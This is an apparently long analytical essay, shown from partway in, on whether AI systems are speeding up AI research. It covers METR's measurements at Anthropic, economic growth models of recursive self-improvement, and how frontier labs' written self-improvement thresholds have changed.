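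A single halving time is an average over a whole period, so it can't show whether progress sped up after 2016, when Google's architecture searches began. The margin of error is also wide. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from about 5 to 14 months, so a speed-up of 20 or 30% from AutoML would be too small to detect.

Part of Epoch AI's trend may come from older inventions that help more as models grow, rather than from new progress. Suppose that the Transformer was $N$ times as efficient as the older LSTM at the model sizes of 2018, and $10N$ times as efficient at those of 2025. Even if nobody improved anything in between, measured efficiency would rise tenfold in seven years, or 39% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues to argue that two such changes explain most of the trend, namely the Transformer and the 2022 Chinchilla correction to how developers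 divide computation between a larger model and more training text.

The Chinchilla paper corrected a tuning error of the kind AutoML is meant to prevent. The error probably lasted so long because finding it required many very large training runs, which are also too expensive for automatic tuning.

Apart from these two changes, the essay puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, contributed a factor of two or three. Five smaller changes together contributed less than a factor of 1.5. One of the five, SwiGLU, is the only item on this list whose development involved an automatic search, so search accounts for a very small part of the total.

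These are rough estimates by someone who disclaims expertise in training language models, but the essay checks them against a real case. NanoChat, the small language model that Ning and colleagues' agents later improved, matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training NanoChat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software fitted to particular machines 2.5, and better training text 8. These factors were chosen to multiply to 600, so they show only that the explanation is possible. If it is right, better learning algorithms alone halved the computation needed about every three years, a much slower pace than the headline figures.

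This breakdown has no separate entry for automatic tuning. It assumes that developers' settings were always close to the best, apart from the Chinchilla error. That is a little generous, since many papers copied a poor learning rate from GPT-3. But the breakdown suggests how AutoML could have been valuable without showing up in the trend, since the totals don't count losses that a tuner prevented by keeping settings near their best.

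### Speed records and software vulnerabilities

Public competitions provide a finer measure, because each record has a date and many contests fix the hardware. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared many such records in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looking for a change in the rate of improvement around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

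Seven of the series track improvements in algorithms, and none has clearly accelerated. The two closest to AI research are speed contests for training small models. In the nanoGPT contest, the goal is to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and training time has fallen about 700-fold since GPT-2. AI systems are credited with five contributions, a fairly small share of the total. Progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025 but has been regular since September, and uncredited AI help could be one reason it resumed.

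The goal of the other contest is to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 on one GPU as quickly as possible. An AI system from the company Hiverge set the latest recognised record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Improvements this large are not unusual in this contest.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the most useful long record because it covers most of the AutoML years. Tests of every version on the same machine show a gain of about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

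The other four series are weak evidence about 2026, because a change that began in January could hardly have shown up in most of them by August. Nobody has improved the record for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text since October 2023. The maker of Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, publishes the program's speed once a year, and the latest figure is from 2025. Mathematicians have lowered the proven upper bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices only six times since 2010. A public library of hard planning problems gets updates more often, but its records do not reliably show who used AI.

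The number of software vulnerabilities that people found and reported, by contrast, rose sharply:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

AI's role is clearest in OpenSSL, where METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI. It is less clear how much the rise matters in practice. One security firm counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had used rose only 10%. Attacks can follow a discovery by months or years, so that gap may close.

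METR thought mathematical discovery had probably accelerated too, but found this hard to measure. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence.

METR offers several possible reasons why vulnerability discovery accelerated when progress on algorithms did not. People may have spent more on it. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. Language models may be better suited to this kind of problem. The data on vulnerabilities may be better, since poor records tend to hide an acceleration.

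Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for AI research. A company benefits from keeping a faster training method secret, whereas software makers usually have to disclose a vulnerability so that users install the fix. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently, but none of the seven series includes this gain. Outsiders may also have weaker tools. For example, Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models.

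The flat algorithm series are therefore good evidence that public progress had not jumped by the summer of 2026, but we can't infer much from them about what was happening inside the companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

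Staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Labour uplift also differs from progress, because an engineer who writes eight times as much code may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

METR then got a much closer look at Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

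The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Indices of this kind give each model an ability $\theta$ and each test item a difficulty $b$, then choose the values so that the predicted chance of success,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

fits the results as well as possible. The number $a$ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of success. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they took different tests.

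METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

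According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders, who had only the public models, could not rule out that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old pace.

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Another possibility is that other companies have accelerated less.

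The finding is also narrower than some news coverage suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests used to build it. Gaining twice as many points a year need not mean twice as many discoveries or twice the improvement in work that is hard to score.

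Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of much of the key evidence because they cannot check it themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusions deserve more weight than a company's description of itself, because METR saw the data and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

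Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording obscured this. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between "about two" and "not yet two" matters for the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold.

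### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

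The words "end-to-end" matter because a large gain in one part of the process can have little effect on the whole, as happened with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini.

The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors. By that loose definition, using Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo was already part of recursive self-improvement.

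The two statements may both be true. AI could have done much of the work behind recent gains without speeding up overall progress, if further gains had become harder to find or if AI had replaced human effort. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The October report is the better evidence on pace because it compares progress with an earlier trend. Google had a reason to be cautious in a safety assessment, because a finding of acceleration could bring demands for stronger safeguards. But a company also has a reason to make its technology sound impressive in an interview.

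### Separating AI's share from other causes

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. To reach such a figure, an analyst has to subtract the effects of every other cause of faster progress and then decide how much of the remainder AI produced, and each step adds uncertainty.

Training compute is the easiest cause to remove. Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain, their growth rates add up:

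$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{training compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}.$$

If scores rise faster while training compute grows at its old rate, something else must be responsible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is probably the best-supported step in the argument, because METR had Anthropic's own compute data. METR also had staff numbers, so it could account for hiring, although headcount is a poor measure of how good the new researchers are.

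New training methods are much harder to remove. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability, judging them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

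Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI did far less of the research. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of written reasoning from the effects of more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, because all three arrived within a few months.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, partway through METR's baseline period. The baseline may therefore average a slow period with a faster one, which would make the later pace look more unusual than it was. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and attributes the larger role to AI only for the current pace.

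A related argument is that reinforcement learning gave progress a temporary boost. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that amount tenfold without buying many more chips, but it cannot keep doing so. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. At the time, the length of task that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In November 2026, METR still measured a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived, though the prediction also covers 2027.

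The sharpest dispute concerns the computation used for experiments, as opposed to the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is computing for research and development. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them. Tadepalli concludes that after allowing for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

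For example, suppose that AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, so that the pace of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised the pace to $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ times its original level, which is 46% of the total increase. But if the company had bought the computing power first, the pace would already have been $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times the original, and adding AI would have accounted for the remaining 63%. AI's share depends on the order because the two inputs together raise the pace by more than the sum of their separate effects. And if the company bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also contributed indirectly to that part of the increase.

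The 80% is therefore a judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If AI supplied just under half, those figures would be about 1.45 and 1.3.

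Measurements from the AutoML years would have been too imprecise to detect a 1.3-fold effect, so the difference between the two periods is less certain than it looks. The year 2026 seems to stand out partly because somebody took measurements inside a company.

Better records of compute use could narrow the dispute over AI's share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If the compute Anthropic used for experiments grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's objection would be much weaker.

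## Growth models: when automation adds up and when it runs away

AutoML saved researchers a lot of work, yet the trend in algorithmic progress has not visibly changed. Both can be true in economists' models of research, where automating a fixed part of the work speeds up progress for a while and leaves the field slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Progress runs away only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make the next improvement come sooner.

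### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share $s$ of the work on a project becomes $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes $(1-s)+s/k$ years, so the total speed rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}, \quad\text{which can never exceed}\quad \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If tuning is 10% of the work and automation makes it instant, the project goes at most 1.11 times as fast. At 50% the limit is 2 times, and at 95% it is 20 times. Going from 95% to 99% raises the limit from 20 to 100 times, so the last few per cent matter most. Nobody has measured what share of research AutoML took over, but tuning and network design are a small part of a researcher's job, so the share was surely much closer to 10% than to 95%.

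The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but that mix may change. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, discusses Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, neither could more than double. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers find some use for the extra code, even if each further line is worth less. Kwa's preferred formula gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$ for a researcher's whole output.

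Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the figure depends on how much the extra code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Correcting for the middle of that range would reduce Kwa's estimate to about 2. Something similar probably happened with tuning, since a team with an automatic tuner can run more trials instead of finishing sooner.

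### A fixed search space runs out

Classical AutoML is also limited because people write its list of options in advance. A better search method can find the best option on that list sooner, but it can't find one that isn't there. Random search within the list also has diminishing returns. Yang and colleagues' 214 random designs from the DARTS space averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If such scores followed a bell curve, the best design would average 97.38% in 10 trials, 97.61% in 100, and 97.78% in 1,000. Going from 10 trials to 100 would add about 0.22 points, and the next 900 trials would add only 0.17. The best of the 214 real designs scored 97.56%, slightly less than the bell curve predicts, so the real gains probably shrink even faster.

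*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches soon picks them clean, and a faster robot of the same height is then no use. A research agent can write new operations, so it can find improvements that a 2018 architecture search could not, but it may still exhaust the ones within its reach.

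In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that stop once AI has finished the parts of the problem it is good at. For example, a program that runs on a chip at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in speeding up existing code, and least where it takes many, as in designing architectures.

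### The standard research model

To find out what automation does to the pace of progress over many years, economists use a model that goes back to Charles Jones's work on growth in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{\phi}\,F(L,C)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is research labour by people or AI, and $C$ is computing power for experiments. The function $F$ combines $L$ and $C$ into research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones.

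Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\theta A^{\phi-1}F^{\lambda}$. If $\phi$ is below 1, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as $A$ rises, because the easy ideas have gone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that $\phi$ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. A field like this needs more effort every year just to keep its pace. For the growth rate to stay constant, the rise in $F^{\lambda}$ has to cancel the fall in $A^{\phi-1}$, which happens when

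$$g_A = r\,g_F, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_F$ are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. The number $r$, the return to research, is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 1 for language models, because efficiency and research inputs have both about tripled each year.

If tuning becomes instant and gives research effort a one-time, permanent boost of 11%, algorithms improve faster for a while. But the remaining ideas also become harder sooner than they would have, so the growth rate gradually returns to $r\,g_F$, which depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. With $r=1$, algorithms end up 11% more efficient than they would have been, which puts a field that triples its efficiency every year five weeks ahead. Making half of all research work instant would put the field about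 seven and a half months ahead, and making 95% instant would put it 2.7 years ahead.

No existing measurement of algorithmic progress could detect a five-week lead. A steady trend also doesn't show that AutoML contributed nothing. If ideas were getting harder to find, steady progress required extra effort, and AutoML may have supplied some of it, along with hiring and faster chips.

### When automated research speeds itself up

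The result changes if AI does all of the research. Suppose that AI systems can replace human researchers completely, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Leave aside computing for experiments for a moment, so that effort depends only on labour. Substituting $A$ for $F$ gives

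$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\phi}A^{\lambda}=A^{\phi+\lambda},\qquad\text{so the growth rate is proportional to } A^{\phi+\lambda-1}.$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if $\phi+\lambda>1$, or equivalently if $r>1$. This means research accelerates itself if doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, because the gain is then more than enough to double the effort again.

For example, suppose that research is fully automated and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. If $\phi+\lambda=1.2$, the second doubling takes seven months and the third takes six, and in the model infinitely many doublings occur in just over five years. If $\phi+\lambda=0.8$, the second doubling takes nine months and the fourth takes twelve. Full automation alone therefore does not guarantee a runaway.

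AutoML was never in this position, because its labour did not grow as its results improved. A better network could reduce the compute each trial needed, but developers usually used the spare compute to train larger models, which raised the compute per trial again.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Automated researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If the chips are fixed, $L$ can grow with $A$ while $C$ cannot. What happens then depends on how easily labour can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for each case:

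| Labour and experimental computing | Condition for self-acceleration | Return to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily ($\sigma>1$) | $\phi+\lambda>1$ | $r>1$ |
| Replace each other partly ($\sigma=1$) | $\phi+(1-\gamma)\lambda>1$ | $r>1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Are both needed ($\sigma<1$) | $\phi>1$ | no value of $r$ is enough while $\phi<1$ |

In the middle row, $1-\gamma$ is the exponent on labour. With Ryan Greenblatt's value of 0.55, $r$ must exceed 1.8. In the bottom row, more thinking cannot make up for missing experiments, so effort stops growing. Self-acceleration then requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

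*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of $r$, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, all with wide margins of error. Taken at face value, most would allow self-acceleration in the top row, only the language model estimate would in the middle row, and none would in the bottom row.

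The value of $\sigma$ is therefore crucial, but it is still uncertain. It is the percentage by which a company raises its computing per employee when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, which means that computing and labor substitute easily for each other. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and those models have grown so fast that one such experiment has become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

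They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

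The TasteVal results suggest that better choices can replace some experiments, at least when each experiment fits on one GPU.

AutoML made the opposite substitution, using more computing to save labour. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks to make choices that a researcher would have made by judgement after training far fewer. This makes sense when chips are cheap and researchers are scarce. In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, labour would be plentiful and experiments scarce, so more searches of this kind would add little. Such a laboratory would need methods more like muTransfer, which used theory to let developers avoid tuning runs at full size.

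### Cotra's calculation

Researchers can also run the models backwards, inferring the labour uplift from a measured pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started from the doubling that METR had measured and asked how much AI must be speeding up researchers to cause it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

Suppose that algorithms supply a share $a$ of normal progress, and that training compute supplies the rest and keeps growing at its old rate. If the total pace doubles, algorithms must improve $x$ times as fast, where

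$$a\,x+(1-a)=2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1+a}{a}.$$

If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, $x$ is 2.5, and if they supply half, it is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally for improving algorithms, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{0.5}C^{0.5}$. If experimental computing follows its old trend, labour has to increase by a factor of $x^2$, or between 4 and 9, to multiply that pace by $x$.

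This is the uplift needed when the acceleration begins. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift would reach about 10 times after several months, but calls the figure very uncertain. An uplift of that size would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

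Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This is weak support, because earlier reports of this kind were probably too high. In April 2026 the median in Anthropic's survey was 4 times, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the true figure at about 1.55 times.

The answer also depends heavily on the exponents, as this table shows. The rows for exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 keep Redwood's assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

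| Assumptions | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Cotra, at the start | 4 to 9 times |
| Cotra, after several months | about 10 times |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times |

Redwood Research considers all three of its exponents at least somewhat plausible. The last row comes from Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Redwood Research doubts that statement, and METR's measurement makes it look even less likely, since a 40-fold uplift is far above what even staff members report.

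Cotra also attributes the whole doubling to AI in this calculation, whereas METR attributed about 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert that share into AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. Using 1.7 instead of 2 lowers the initial uplift from 4 to 9 times to 3 to 6 times. If Anthropic also expanded its experimental computing in step with its labour, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to, a full doubling would have required an uplift of only 2 to 3 times.

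These figures are all far above what AutoML could have supplied. By the same reasoning, a smaller gain in engineering speed has a much smaller effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI that made engineers 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress.

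Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A current uplift of 10 times shows that AI is a large part of today's research effort, but not that the effort will keep growing by itself, which depends on $r$ and $\sigma$.

### Tasks that resist automation

The condition for self-acceleration started from AI that can do all research tasks. Tadepalli's paper drops this assumption and lets the share of tasks that AI can do, $\alpha$, grow as AI improves. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then go at most

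$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as fast as people alone could manage, where $\sigma$ now measures how well one research task can stand in for another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, $\sigma$ is 0 and this is the bottleneck formula again. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half of all tasks raises the limit from 2 times to about 6.

Self-acceleration now requires the cost of running AI to fall fast enough to supply more labour, and AI to take on new tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that has to exceed 1. For classical AutoML the second return was practically zero, because tuning a model did not enable the tuner to do any more of the researcher's job. This is the clearest difference between AutoML and research agents, which take on new kinds of work as the language models behind them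 improve.

For current AI, Tadepalli estimates the return on new tasks at 3.45 and the return on cheaper AI at 1.07, which is barely above the requirement. The first estimate comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This is a big assumption, because long tasks are not always the hard ones. But the return on cheaper AI is the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so a moderate error in the return on new tasks would often make no difference.

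In 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so its results are not evidence against the view that computing is the real obstacle.

### Limits on computing

One version of that objection is that some algorithmic improvements help only models trained with a lot of compute, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might be unable to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and derives that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows only as fast as OpenAI has projected, models would reliably complete month-long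 tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found so many improvements for large models because their employers kept building larger ones. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for other kinds of improvement and might find them.

Companies keep adding chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year even if labour stays the same. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, a slower feedback loop that the software-only models leave out. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Limits on computing power are therefore a better argument against a long runaway than against another year or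 two of faster progress.

### What the models leave to measurement

Cunningham and colleagues turned their condition into a test a company could apply. They calculated that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and the reported uplift rose from roughly nothing to fourfold. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure was probably too high.

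This average may already be out of date. If uplift really rose from 4 times in the spring to 12 times in the autumn, and the models gained seven points or fewer in between, the recent figure would be above 15%. But the two uplift numbers come from different kinds of self-report, so the comparison is a reason to measure again, not evidence that Anthropic has crossed the line. In its note on the paper, METR (2026) says that the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress, and that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

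Past trends may also be a poor guide to the return to research. The formula $r=g_A/g_F$ holds only while growth is steady, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI gets cheaper to run would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about a runaway, more than all the other inputs together.

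The ideal test of whether labour can replace computing would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, computing is not yet the bottleneck. If it would achieve almost nothing, automated researchers on the same chips would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

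## How written thresholds would have classified past systems

The AutoML systems of the past decade would not have met any of Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's self-improvement thresholds, which is the right result. A looser rule, such as a ban on AI that builds better AI, would have covered all of them. A company in late 2026 is much harder to classify. Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In early November Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company had crossed its threshold, and on 10 November Anthropic declared that it had, citing its overall pace and the models it expected to build next.

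### Anthropic's two routes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) lists several capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

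There are two ways to cross this threshold. One is replacement, which means that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Models that cost up to five times as much as the staff would still count as competitive.

The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. That means double both the rate it would normally expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It also has to be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or generally higher productivity. Finally, the trend has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

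Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

times as much effective compute, not 18 times. The difference is large. An 18-fold year is only $\ln 18/\ln 9 \approx 1.3$ times the normal pace, so a company that misread the rule in this way would trigger it far too early.

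If training compute kept tripling each year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of $81/3=27$, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. By Cotra's formula, which weights labour and experiments equally, researchers would have to work about nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

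### Three years of rewording

Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly:

| Date | What would have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No threshold for AI research, only one for AI that can survive and copy itself without help |
| October 2024 | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating progress |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels with separate safeguards |
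| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with a clarification that it refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the fastest earlier pace |

Anthropic had to clarify its February wording in April because readers had found two meanings in it. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have referred either to AI capabilities or to the output of researchers (Anthropic, 2026). In March, Anthropic's staff already thought that AI had made them about four times as productive, so under the second meaning the company might have crossed the threshold before it clarified the wording.

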